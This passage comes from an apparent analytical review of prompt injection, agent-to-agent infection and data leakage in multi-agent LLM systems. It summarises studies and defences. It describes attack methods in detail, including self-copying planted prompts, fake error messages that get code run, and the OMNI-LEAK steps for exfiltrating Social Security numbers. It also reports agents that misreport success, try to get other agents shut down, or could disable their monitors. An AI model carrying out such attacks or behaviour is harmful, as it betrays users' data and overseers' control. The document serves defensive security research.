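The result holds however rare false claims are, so it is less bleak than it may seem. If one refund request in 1,000 is false, an agent that always pays makes one mistake per 1,000 requests, and an agent that never pays makes 999. Which is better depends on the size of the refunds and how many more false claims would arrive once people learned that the agent always pays.

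The proof no longer applies if the agent can check the claim through a separate channel. For example, department heads might record approvals in a finance system that only they can write to. The agent would look up the request there and find an approval in one case but not the other, so it would no longer have identical information about the two. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that a trusted verifier would remove the ambiguity, and that their theorem does not show that indistinguishable cases exist in every deployment.

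This remedy also answers part of their criticism of CaMeL-style isolation, which they expect to make agents ignore genuine approvals. A fixed plan can include steps to look up the approval and pay only if it exists, so the email triggers the check but cannot change its result.

They reply that each method of checking covers only some claims, while an attacker can make endless different ones. For example, an email might say that an important client has been waiting since Monday and may leave. No database records whether that is true, and asking the user each time brings back the problem of fatigue. A separate channel therefore works best for actions that an organisation can list in advance, such as payments, deletions and releases of confidential files. Many companies already refuse refunds without a recorded approval, and accept that this will sometimes delay an employee whose manager has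 only agreed verbally.

Clear limits from the user also help. In 100 scenarios without an attacker, a colleague's email contained one request the agent could carry out and another that required contacting an outsider. GPT-5.2 contacted the outsider in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that external messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two.

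### The defence trilemma

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, proved a theorem about wrappers, which are programs that rewrite a prompt before the model reads it. They give each prompt *x* a score *f*(*x*) for how badly the model behaves in response. Prompts that score below a threshold τ are safe, and those above it are unsafe. A wrapper *D* turns each prompt *x* into a new prompt *D*(*x*), and ideally it would have three properties:

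- **Continuity:** similar prompts get similar rewrites.
- **Utility preservation:** safe prompts stay as they are, so *D*(*x*) = *x* whenever *f*(*x*) < τ.
- **Completeness:** every rewritten prompt is safe, so *f*(*D*(*x*)) < τ for all *x*.

The theorem is that no wrapper can have all three. It holds if both safe and unsafe prompts exist, the score changes continuously from one prompt to the next, and the space of prompts is connected, meaning that it forms a single piece.

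To see why, suppose the prompts are the points on a line from 0 to 1, each point's score equals its position, and the threshold is 0.5. The wrapper must leave every point below 0.5 where it is, including 0.49, 0.499 and points still closer to 0.5. Because the wrapper is continuous, it must also leave 0.5 where it is. That point stays on the threshold, so the wrapper is not complete. A proof-checking program has verified the general proof, which extends this idea.

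Bhatt and colleagues prove a stronger result, because one borderline prompt might not matter much. If the score rises beyond the threshold faster than the wrapper can bring it down, a whole region of unsafe prompts remains unsafe.

The theorem does not hold without all of its assumptions. On the same line, a wrapper could leave everything below 0.5 alone and send everything else to 0. This wrapper would be complete and preserve utility, but it would not be continuous. Ordinary filters are not continuous either. If two nearly identical emails fall on opposite sides of the cut-off, the filter blocks only one. Bhatt and colleagues state that the theorem does not cover blocklists, classifiers that reject input, training, changes to the model's architecture, output filters or human review. They add that if the model's behaviour at the threshold is harmless, such as a polite refusal, the borderline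 failure is harmless too.

Real prompts are also sequences of separate tokens, not points in a connected space. Under a version of the theorem that does not assume continuity, a complete wrapper that preserves utility must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. This hardly restricts defences, since a filter can meet the condition by replacing every attack with the same harmless notice.

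The experiments add little. The main check used a "wrapper" that changed nothing, so the unsafe prompts were bound to remain unsafe. A more demanding check confirmed the theorem's prediction that three cases would stay unsafe. But the test prompts were requests typed directly to a chatbot, which is closer to jailbreaking than to prompt injection through an email in an agent's mailbox. The theorem also gives each prompt one fixed score, whereas the same email can be harmless or hostile depending on what the user has authorised. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's argument is less general but fits agents better.

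### Managing the risk as banks manage fraud

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) contains the widely quoted statement that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully "solved". The best argument for that view is that a browser agent's work is so broad. The agent may read emails, shared documents, forums and any web page, and it can do much of what its user can do. It can follow a plan fixed in advance when handling an invoice query, but not when doing an open-ended task on the web. OpenAI accepts that the nature of prompt injection makes firm guarantees difficult. In one of its tests, an agent that was supposed to write an out-of-office reply read a planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

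OpenAI still considers it worthwhile to work on defences. It trained an automated attacker to find new attacks, and it retrains the agent on those that succeed. The attacker can simulate how the agent will respond before settling on an attack, and it has access to the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders cannot see. OpenAI hopes to find attacks before criminals do and to make them steadily harder to carry out. Anthropic takes a similar position. It calls a 1% attack success rate a "meaningful risk", but aims for agents that can do high-value tasks without significant danger from prompt injection.

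On this view, prompt injection resembles payment fraud. Banks have never eliminated fraud, but they make it harder, watch for it, cap the losses and refund customers. An AI developer can likewise combine a model trained to resist injection, a detector, limited permissions and approval for serious actions, so that an attack must get past all of them.

The layers add more protection when they fail on different attacks. Suppose a model obeys 5% of attacks and a detector misses 10%. If the failures are unrelated, only 0.5% of attacks get through. But an attack written in the style of a routine business note may get past both, and the rate could then be close to 5%. Nasr and colleagues found that adaptive attacks still worked against several guardrails combined. A limit in ordinary code, such as the lack of any tool that reads prices, does not fail in this way because an attack's wording cannot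 change it.

Willison argues that blocking 99% of attacks is a failing grade in application security, because an attacker will look for the remaining 1%. His argument is persuasive for an agent that holds something worth a long search, but less so for one whose worst mistake could do little harm, since attackers may not find the effort worthwhile.

The comparison with fraud is weakest for stolen information. A bank can often reverse a payment and usually learns of the loss when a customer complains. A company may never learn that an agent has leaked a file, and OpenAI's guide for companies acknowledges that disclosure cannot always be undone. If the furniture maker's assistant sends a wrong payment date, the clerk can correct it the next morning, but nobody can take back a rival's prices once the assistant has sent them to the timber merchant. The furniture maker could therefore reasonably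 let the assistant answer questions about payment dates unsupervised, as long as it cannot access the price records.

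## How a network of agents gives an attacker more ways in

The furniture maker might divide its assistant's work among five agents to keep its price records away from suppliers' emails. One reads the mail, one looks up company records, one reads suppliers' websites, one sends replies, and an orchestrator assigns the tasks. But many researchers would expect this network to be harder to defend than the single assistant because it has a larger attack surface, meaning more places where an attacker can get in or extend their access. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) take this view in their survey *LLM agents security duality*, although they rate research on the dangers of interacting agents as largely exploratory.

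The argument has four premises:

- **Entry points.** A network reads outside text in more places. The old assistant read only email, but a hostile supplier can now plant an instruction on a website too.
- **Links.** Agents pass text to each other. If the mail agent summarises the timber merchant's email, a planted instruction may travel in the summary and reach agents that never read outside mail.
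- **Trust.** An agent tends to act on a message from a fellow agent with less suspicion than it would show a stranger's email.
- **Inheritance.** When one agent starts another, the new agent often receives the first one's permissions and memory, whether or not its task requires them.

If all four premises hold, an attacker who hijacks the most exposed agent can work towards the most powerful one. The premise about entry points is the weakest, because entry points come from the tools rather than from the number of agents. A single assistant with access to both email and websites would read the same text.

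### Counting the links

If every agent can message every other, a network of *n* agents has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links. If they all communicate through one orchestrator, the network has *n* − 1 links, one for each worker.

| Agents | Links if all can talk | Links through one orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 4 |
| 20 | 190 | 19 |

Four times as many agents therefore means 19 times as many links in the first arrangement. But the number of links is a poor measure of the danger, because links differ in what they can carry. An attacker can do almost nothing with a link that passes only an invoice number, but can send any instruction through one that passes whole emails. A network with few links can also have a weak point, since an attacker who hijacks the orchestrator of 20 agents can send orders to all 19 workers.

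The chance that planted text survives each hand-off matters more than the number of links. Suppose a hijacked agent has 19 links, and the text has a 2% chance of hijacking the agent at the other end of each one. On average it hijacks 0.38 others, so the attack soon dies out. An agent with four links and a 50% chance on each hijacks two others on average, so the attack grows. *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (2026) gives a similar condition, which does not include the number of links, for agents that chat in pairs: an infection keeps growing if the probability of catching it is more than twice the probability of recovering.

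*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measured this kind of spread among 30 simulated agents that exchanged files. Agents infected early passed the planted text to an average of 1.3 to 2.1 others, and a few agents and files caused most of the spread. The number of infected agents rose by only about one every two time steps, because an infected file had no effect until another agent came across it.

### From self-copying prompts to newer models

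The comparison with disease became popular after *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) tested planted text that instructed each agent to repeat it to the next. In the test chains, one agent read an email, PDF or web page, and others, such as a summariser and an editor, refined the result. The agents ran on GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 Turbo. The attack's success rate was about 20% lower when each agent saw only part of the earlier conversation than when every agent saw all of it, because a single agent that ignored the text stopped it from spreading further. When agents saw only part of the conversation, planted text that did not copy itself rarely got beyond the second agent.

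Lee and Tiwari also let 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents chat in random pairs, starting with one agent whose instructions they had replaced. In the group of 50, the infection reached every agent in about 11 turns. The spread depended on a weakness in the agents' memory. Each agent recalled the three memories that scored highest for importance, recency and relevance, and a model assigned the importance score. The planted text manipulated that model into rating the text's importance 10 out of 10. Without this manipulation, the text scored about 2 and the infection died out within a few turns.

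Those models are now old, and newer ones vary widely in how susceptible they are. In *Mind Viruses* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 was completely immune to similar messages. It deleted the planted text from its own instruction file and warned the next agent. GPT-5.4 was roughly as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5, so a more capable model is not always safer. Agents were much more susceptible if they could edit a file that the harness loaded into their standing instructions. Without such a file, they often overlooked the message the next time they started up.

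### False reports to an orchestrator

An orchestrator decides what to do next partly based on its workers' status reports, such as "done" or "access denied". *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) shows how an attacker can exploit this. In its basic example, a user asks to see a file that contains a fake error message saying the file must be run as a program before anyone can view it. The file-reading agent reports this as a real error. The orchestrator then tells another agent to run the file, which gives the attacker control of the computer.

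The researchers tested three open-source frameworks with models from OpenAI and Google, running each variant of the attack ten times. When the attack came from a web page, the five set-ups ran the malicious code in 45% to 64% of attempts, averaged over models. The paper's figures for individual models imply somewhat higher averages for most set-ups. One combination of model and orchestrator ran the code every time. GPT-4o never ran such code when a user asked for it directly, but systems built on it did so in 58% to 90% of these web attacks.

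Some systems ran the code even though one of their agents had recognised the danger. In several runs, a coding agent wrote warnings beside the code but reported success to the orchestrator, which then told the coding agent to run it. Triedman and colleagues call such agents confused deputies because they make an outsider's request look like a report from another agent in the system.

They also treat the attack as distinct from indirect prompt injection, which almost never worked in their tests. But they tried only three existing injection templates, and a false error message that makes agents act against their user's wishes also counts as prompt injection if the term is defined by authority and effect. Their baselines did not include a single agent with the same tools, which might have acted on the same message. The study is strong evidence that these systems were easy to deceive, but it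 does not show how much of the problem came from having several agents.

### What a new agent inherits

In *When Child Inherits*, Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026) studied what happens when one agent starts another to help it. They worked mainly with OpenClaw, a popular open-source framework for personal agents. In one demonstration, they told the main agent to read out a particular file whenever someone mentioned popcorn. They then had it start a helper to tell jokes about history, and gave the helper no instructions about the file. When someone mentioned popcorn in the helper's chat, the helper read out the file.

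A planted instruction could spread the same way. If each new agent receives a full copy of its parent's memory, an instruction in the first agent's memory reaches every agent descended from it. Deleting the instruction from the parent later does not remove it from the copies.

OpenClaw also gave helpers nearly all its tools by default, regardless of their task. One helper could shut down another with the same parent just because someone asked it to. A hijacked agent might use this to shut down an agent that was monitoring it.

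Cai and colleagues assumed that the attacker already controlled one agent, and they demonstrated the attacks without reporting success rates. They reproduced the flaws with models from five other companies, which suggests that they come from the framework. Two other frameworks, Agent Zero and Hermes, were less exposed. Both start each helper with instructions written for its role and lack some of the features that caused problems in OpenClaw.

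### Which routes work best

In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) compared 14 routes into a six-agent system that analysed financial documents. They wrote 50 attacks for each route, tried them on three models from 2024, and reported the highest of the three success rates. Attacks through documents and other tool outputs succeeded 43% of the time. The rate was 31% for messages between agents, 28% for attacks on how the orchestrator coordinated the work, and 19% for text a user typed.

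Ordinary outside content was therefore still the easiest way in. Messages between agents mainly let an attacker spread from one hijacked agent to others. If an attacker hijacks one agent 43% of the time and can then use it to hijack a second 31% of the time, both steps succeed in about 13% of attempts, assuming they are independent. Because the figures are the worst results from three old models, they are more useful for comparing routes than for predicting how often an attack would work today.

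### Six agents and twenty researchers

In a less controlled study, *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six OpenClaw agents email accounts, group chat, lasting memory and the ability to run commands. They then invited 20 researchers to spend two weeks trying to break them. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6.

One researcher convinced an agent called Ash to help write a "constitution" for the group chat. Ash saved a link to it in memory, but the text was on a web page the researcher could still edit. The researcher later added invented holidays with special rules. When someone reminded Ash of one holiday, it tried to get other agents to shut down. It also removed people from the chat because the page listed them as banned. Ash then sent the link to another agent, Jarvis, and explained the rules without being told to. The paper documents that Jarvis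 received the link, but not that it obeyed the rules.

Other attempts failed. A researcher tried to make an agent broadcast a malicious message to other agents, but the agent refused every version, including one hidden in an image. In another case, the habit of sharing information that had spread Ash's constitution also spread a warning. An agent called Doug told a second, Mira, that a researcher's requests looked like manipulation, and Mira agreed to stop complying.

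Shapira and colleagues call the study exploratory and report no success rates. One success proves that an attack is possible, but these cases can't show whether networks spread attacks more often than warnings.

### When an attack does not spread

*An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues, October 2026) describes a group chat in which three agents and a human took turns to speak. One agent knew a secret and had instructions to keep it. Prompt injection made it reveal the secret in only one case, and the other two agents did not repeat it.

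This is weak evidence that networks resist infection. The researchers ran each test three to five times, with agents based on Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024. They also measured whether the other agents repeated a secret, which differs from obeying a planted instruction and passing it on. Other injected prompts in the same chat made agents break simple rules up to 40% of the time. In a separate system with a lead agent, a request for a secret key failed in all five trials, but succeeded in three of five when the attacker could repeat it up to 15 times.

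Claude Sonnet 4.6's resistance is a better reason to doubt that infection is inevitable. How much one resistant agent helps depends on how the agents are connected. In a chain, it can stop planted text from going any further, but if all the agents can talk to each other, the text can take another path.

### Whether a second agent can serve as a check

A second agent may add little scrutiny if it relies on the same source as the first. *Agents of Chaos* describes a researcher who emailed the agents Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner and warning that an impostor had taken over the owner's chat account. Both agents rightly rejected the email. But they checked the claim by asking the chat account, where an impostor would also have reassured them, and then took each other's agreement as confirmation.

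*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested teamwork more systematically, without an attacker. It compared one agent with a team of nine, a manager and eight coders, using five Claude models. The task was to write a program that decided which patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

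No program could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 of them at $4,000 each. Even if it discharged the other 73 at $500 each, the average would be $1,445. The agents therefore had to decide how much safety to give up.

Teams generally did worse than single agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only 1 for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.1. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. Tests of a single agent, or of a team on a different task, are therefore a poor guide to how a team will behave.

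Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. Agents in teams tested the finished sepsis program less often, noticed harm less often, and were less likely to try to fix it when they did. Across all five models, the single agent's advantage averaged 24 points, but it shrank to 4 when the researchers controlled for these three behaviours.

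That analysis is correlational. The model that labelled the agents' behaviour also had access to the outcome of each run, which could have biased its labels, although it had to support each one with a quotation. On the news task, Opus 4.7 was the only model for which the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap.

Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems across the whole system. A group chat helped somewhat for two models on the sepsis task. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system and to make one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program. This brought the teams close to the single agent's results in most cases, though the Opus 4.6 team still fell 8 points short on the news task.

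These results suggest that a reviewer may not look beyond its own part of the work, though they do not measure how often a second agent would spot a planted instruction. At the furniture maker, an agent that checks replies only for accuracy might let a price list through because every price on it is correct. An agent responsible for everything that leaves the company, with the power to stop any message, would be a better safeguard. But planted text could hijack that agent too, because it would still have to read the messages it checks.

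### Defences at the links

Besides protecting each agent, a company can protect the connections between agents. Paul and Nandy tested four such defences, separately and together. The table gives the attack success rate for each kind of route.

| Defence | User input | Tool outputs | Messages between agents | Orchestrator's coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
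| Signed messages with a record of origin | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Checks on text entering or leaving each agent | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Tools limited by role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Monitoring for unusual message patterns | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Paul and Nandy report an overall rate of 31.2% without the defences and 4.2% with all four. But they used a fixed set of attacks, and they warn that attackers who adapt to the defences may succeed more often.

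**Authenticated messages.** A cryptographic signature proves which agent sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way. Proof of identity would have stopped another attack in *Agents of Chaos*, in which an outsider copied the owner's display name, opened a new private chat and got Ash to delete its memory files. But a hijacked agent can still sign messages, so if the furniture maker's mail agent passes on the merchant's planted instruction, the signature will be genuine.

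The record of origin addresses this problem by showing the orchestrator that the request began in an outsider's email. Software should enforce the distinction, because a label that a model only reads offers limited protection. Lee and Tiwari found that labelling each message with its sender's name lowered attack success by only 5%. Combining this label with a special mark on agents' text blocked every attack they tried. The mark alone had also blocked every attack at first, but 76% got through after they adapted their attack to it, so the combination might also fail against an adapted attack.

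Peters-Gill and colleagues use software to enforce the record of which data is untrusted. In their tests, a few attacks got past the CaMeL defence because data lost its "untrusted" label as it passed between agents. In an extended version, data keeps its label when it moves between agents, and no attack in their benchmark succeeded.

**Narrower permissions at each hand-off.** Cai and colleagues propose a registry that fixes each new agent's tools according to its role. An agent could not give a new agent any permission it lacked itself, and software would refuse calls to tools not listed for the role. The new agent would also receive only the parts of its parent agent's memory that its role required. For example, if the furniture maker's records agent started a helper to check invoice 2217, the helper could read invoices but not price lists. In Paul and Nandy's tests, similar limits stopped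 every observed attempt to use a tool outside an agent's role. They did not reduce attacks through messages, because a hijacked agent can still ask another agent that has the right tool.

*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes similar limits for nine agents at a healthcare technology company. An audit had found 12 access keys in one agent's settings. In the new design, a separate program holds the keys and adds them to approved requests, so the agents never receive them. Each agent can contact only approved destinations. Maiti is an executive at the company and runs a security firm. The reported results come mainly from audits of the agents' settings over 90 days, which are weaker evidence than a test against attackers.

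Software can check every message that passes between agents for the expected format, excessive length and text that looks like an instruction. A free-form summary is harder to check than an invoice number. Paul and Nandy's classifier wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless text. If that rate applies independently to each message, a job with 15 harmless messages has about a 30% chance of at least one false alarm. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites earlier work in which defences slowed the spread of malicious instructions but also made it harder for agents to work together.

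All these measures are easiest to apply when one company runs every agent. Reid and colleagues warn that an infection can begin in another organisation's agent and spread along a path that the company cannot see or control.

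## How data leaks inside a network of agents

Data can also leak between agents without an attacker. Suppose a clinic's scheduling agent books a follow-up appointment and asks a second agent to confirm the slot. The second agent needs only a name and a time, but the scheduling agent sends it the patient's whole medical record.

People use the word "leak" for three different events that could follow:

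- **Excess sharing.** An agent that does not need the record now has it in its context window. If the clinic runs both agents and nobody else can read their messages, no outsider has learned anything.
- **Crossing a trust boundary.** The second agent belongs to an outside booking company, or the clinic copies its agents' messages to an outside logging service. Another organisation now holds the record, even if nobody there opens it.
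- **Misuse.** Someone who obtains the record uses it against the patient, for example by selling it.

Excess sharing is far more common than misuse, so a leak rate means little until the reader knows which event the researchers counted.

### What AgentLeak counted

*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) describes a case like the clinic's from an audit of healthcare workflows. The scheduling agent's final confirmation contained nothing improper, but its message to another agent included the patient's complete medical record. A reviewer who read only the confirmation would have approved it.

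The study measured the problem using 1,000 scenarios, split equally between healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. A typical scenario contained 29 private fields, three of which experts judged necessary for the task. Five models from 2024 produced 4,979 usable runs. In each run, the model did the task once as a single agent and once as a pair of agents, an orchestrator and a worker.

The researchers identified seven channels through which data could leak: final outputs, messages between agents, tool inputs, tool results, shared memory, logs and saved files. They measured three of these in every run.

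| Where a field appeared that the task did not need | Single agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Final output | 43.2% | 27.2% |
| Messages between agents | – | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | – | 46.7% |
| Any of these | 43.2% | 68.9% |

Splitting the job between two agents reduced leaks in the final output, possibly because the orchestrator's prompt was more structured. But the overall leak rate rose because two agents have channels that a single agent lacks.

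In 41.7% of all runs, an internal channel leaked but the final output was clean. A check on final outputs would miss about 61% of the runs with a leak in any of the three channels. El Yagoubi and colleagues describe the 41.7% as the share of violations that such a check would miss, but that figure is based on all runs, including those without a leak.

The 68.8% figure depends on counting excess sharing between two agents in the same organisation as a leak. A run counted if even one unneeded field appeared in a message. There were 26 such fields, so if each had an independent 4.4% chance of appearing, 69% of runs would count. The study did not record how many fields leaked in each run, so the figure could reflect many small leaks or the transfer of whole records.

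El Yagoubi and colleagues give a legal reason for this strict definition. They argue that European, American and Quebec privacy rules require organisations to limit even internal sharing of sensitive data to what a task needs. On that reading, the clinic may have broken the law as soon as the record reached the second agent. They leave the exact legal status of such messages to regulators, and they do not claim that all excess sharing breaches confidentiality. Their practical reason is that data in more places gives a later attacker more chances to find it.

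Attacks made little difference to the leak rate. Messages leaked in 69.3% of runs without an attacker and 66.3% of runs with the strongest kind of attacker. A smaller test of four agent frameworks, run without attacks, found rates of 28% to 35%. The paper attributes that gap to the attacks in the main test, but the main test's rate was just as high without an attacker. Differences between the tasks are a more likely cause.

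Another test, with 100 scenarios per model, came closer to measuring data that crosses a trust boundary. Agents put unneeded private data into their requests to outside tools in 62% to 86% of scenarios, depending on the model. Filters that search for fixed patterns would miss many of these leaks, because 82% of the leaks the researchers classified were paraphrases, such as a remark that a patient "is being treated for diabetes" in place of a diagnostic code.

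### Newer models and larger networks

Developers have since replaced all five models, and researchers have only partly repeated the tests on newer ones. In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026) reran 485 of the scenarios, all involving messages between agents with different roles. They used four models and networks of two to ten agents, and measured how often a protected value reached an agent added to the original pair.

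| Model | Scenarios in which an added agent received the value |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 57% to 66% |
| Qwen3-32B | 35% to 50% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21% to 24% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9% to 12% |

The ranges cover different arrangements of agents. None of the added agents, whatever their role, had permission to receive the value, so these rates also measure how far data spreads rather than how much harm it does. Gemini 3.7 Flash rarely passed on account numbers or dates of birth, but it passed on internal notes in 36% of cases and criminal histories in 64%.

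With Qwen3-32B, data leaked in 61% to 63% of scenarios in every arrangement. Adding agents hardly changed how often data leaked, but it increased the number of agents that could receive the leaked data.

The software that connects the agents mattered even more than the model. With the same model and tasks, leak rates ranged from 0.3% in Google's Agent Development Kit to 43.4% in Microsoft's AutoGen. Part of the difference may come from how each framework carries information. In one seven-agent arrangement, AutoGen's agents had to repeat a value in each new message. The value reached an added agent in 34% of runs when that agent was one step away, but in only 3% when the agent was two or more steps away. LangGraph kept earlier information in a shared state, and the extra distance gave no protection there.

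*AgentCIScope* (2026) tested more recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 936 tasks. The models generally completed the tasks with relatively low leak rates, but repeated runs exposed leaks that the first run missed. The choice of framework again affected the results. The test appears to cover individual agents, so it is weak evidence about what these models would put in messages to each other.

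### How OMNI-LEAK got past access controls

An attacker can use the links between agents to steal data that one of them is permitted to read. In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) built a small personnel system with an orchestrator, a database agent and a mail agent. A public table in the database listed employees' departments, and a private table held their Social Security numbers. The database agent could read the private table only when the user had permission. Otherwise, it could not detect that the table existed.

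The attacker had no such permission but could add text to the public table. The attack then ran as follows:

1. The attacker plants instructions in a field meant for a department's name.
2. An employee who may read the private table asks an ordinary question, such as which department Mark works in.
3. The database agent reads the public table to answer, and the planted text enters its context window.
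4. The hijacked agent retrieves the Social Security numbers and returns them to the orchestrator with a request to email them to an outside address.
5. The orchestrator passes the request to the mail agent, which sends the numbers to the attacker.

The access control worked as designed. It confirmed that the employee could read the private table, but nothing checked whether the question required that table or whether its contents could be sent out by email. The agents were confused deputies, using the employee's rights on behalf of someone who had none. If the system had limited the database agent to the data each question needed, a question about Mark's department would have opened only the public table, and the attack would have failed.

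Naik and colleagues wrote ten attacks in two versions, one for an attacker who knew the layout of the database and one for an attacker who did not. They combined these with five ordinary questions and three sizes of database, and ran each combination ten times, for a total of 3,000 runs per model. GPT-4.1-mini was the most vulnerable. When the attacker knew the layout, attacks on it succeeded about once every four to six questions. Attacks were somewhat less successful when the attacker did not know the layout, but some still worked.

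Claude Sonnet 4 was the only one of the five models to resist every attack, and it often identified the planted text as suspicious. Its resistance weakened in a variant without a mail agent, where the planted text asked for the private data to be copied into the public table. An attacker who knew the layout succeeded on about one question in ten. Naik and colleagues suggest that the model's training may have taught it to recognise phishing, which usually involves a suspicious email address.

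A resistant orchestrator did not protect the system when the database agent was weaker. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the orchestrator and GPT-4.1-mini running the database and mail agents, attacks succeeded about once in every 6 to 16 questions. The database agent had paraphrased the planted instructions, so the orchestrator never saw the original wording, which might have revealed the attack.

These models are also out of date. *MAS-Guard* (2026), a paper on defences, comes closest to repeating the test. The original code and data were not available, so it reconstructed the test from the published description with new attack texts.

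### Would the data leak within five days?

Naik and colleagues warn that a low success rate can mislead. They write that in a company of 100 people, a rate of 1 in 500 could leak sensitive data within five days. They don't show their calculation, but the estimate follows if each person asks one question a day, which adds up to 500 questions in five days.

Five days is therefore an average wait and not a deadline. If every question has an independent 1-in-500 chance of causing a leak, the chance of at least one leak in 500 questions is

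1 − (499/500)^500 ≈ 63%

The calculation also assumes that all 100 people are allowed to read the private table and that every question retrieves the planted text. Suppose instead that five people have permission, each asks one question a day, and one question in ten retrieves the text. The attack then gets one chance every two working days, and the average wait for a leak is 1,000 working days. With a model that leaks once in seven chances, the average wait would be 14 working days.

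The rate of 1 in 500 is uncertain. It matches the result for o4-mini, which leaked once in 500 runs on the smallest database when the attacker knew the layout, and never in its other 2,500 runs. One leak in 500 runs is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 90 to 1 in 20,000. Rare failures do add up, so the warning is sound, but the five-day figure is not a forecast for a typical company.

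Employees might also notice an attack before it succeeds. On the medium-sized database, GPT-4.1 answered 98% of ordinary questions correctly without an attack, but only about 63% to 65% when planted text was present. Employees might report the strange answers or dismiss them as ordinary errors.

### When the other agent works for someone else

An agent that negotiates with another company has to send some data across a trust boundary, and it is difficult to send the right amount. *ConVerse* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025) tested this with assistants that planned travel, bought homes or arranged insurance for 12 fictional users. Each assistant could read its user's emails, finances and medical history. The service provider's agent tried to extract private details from the assistant or get it to take unwanted actions.

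Of the 864 attacks, 611 targeted private data. Each request came with a plausible reason. A property agent might ask exactly who visits the user and how often, saying this would help it find a home with a suitable guest room. The assistant should say that the user needs a guest room for family visits, but not that a partner's parents come every month from Vancouver. Removing all of this information would protect the family's privacy but make the search worse.

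Models were poor at giving such summaries. With Claude Sonnet 4, attacks in the property and insurance tasks obtained details instead of a summary in 91% to 94% of cases. They obtained information unrelated to the task in 58% to 72% of cases.

In the travel tasks, the success rate of privacy attacks ranged from 28% against Gemini 2.5 Flash to 89% against GPT-5. Attacks that sought an unwanted action, such as cancelling an existing plan or choosing an expensive extra, succeeded between 2% and 55% of the time. Gomaa and colleagues conclude that more capable models leak more. The tendency holds only loosely, since similarly useful models can leak at different rates. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 both completed more than 95% of the required parts of a travel plan, yet their leak rates were 56% and 89%.

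Such leaks can also occur between cooperative agents. *Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) simulated conversations between two cooperative agents, each with its own user's personal information, and used contextual integrity to decide what they could properly share. Across seven open-weight models, those that shared more of the necessary facts also shared more of the facts they should have withheld. The model that shared the most necessary facts gave 46% of them, along with 4.7% of the facts it should have withheld, while one of the most discreet gave 25% and 0.8%. Six-turn conversations leaked up to three times as much as one-turn conversations. The models were fairly small, so these rates may not apply to the best current ones.

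### Harmless pieces that reveal a secret together

Checking each message separately can miss a leak even if every check is accurate, because someone may be able to work out a secret by combining several messages. Suppose one of the furniture maker's agents is allowed to report the workshop's total pay for March, and another the total for April. Neither total alone reveals anyone's salary, but if the only change between the two months was that one carpenter joined, the difference is the carpenter's pay.

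*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) tested this kind of leak in 119 scenarios. In its main example, one agent can match customer numbers to names, a second knows what each customer bought, and a third knows about insurance claims. An attacker who questions all three learns that a customer called John bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test but has no diagnosed heart condition. The attacker can infer that John is privately worried about his heart.

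The scenarios also included legitimate tasks that required combining answers, so a defence could not succeed by refusing everything.

| How the agents decided whether to answer | Sensitive requests blocked | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Each reasoned step by step about the request | 31% to 39% for two of the three models | 64% to 76% |
| Each also considered what the questioner might be trying to learn | 89% to 97% | 53% to 62% |
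| The agents pooled their records of past questions and voted, and one objection was enough to refuse | 86% to 90% | 66% to 70% |

Voting gave the best balance, but it creates its own privacy problem. The shared record includes the agents' earlier answers, so it brings together the pieces of information that the defence is meant to keep apart.

The success rates are close to a worst case because Patil and colleagues gave the attacker a correct plan for which agents to question and in what order. A real attacker would have to work out that plan, which a hostile agent could do gradually over a long exchange. For this reason, *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, recommends controlling the flow of information between agents.

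*Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) explains in theory why limits on individual agents are not enough. Let *S*ᵢ be the secret that agent *i* holds and *O*ᵢ its output. Mutual information, written *I*(*O*ᵢ; *S*ᵢ), measures how much the output reveals about the secret. A designer can cap it for each agent:

*I*(*O*ᵢ; *S*ᵢ) ≤ εᵢ

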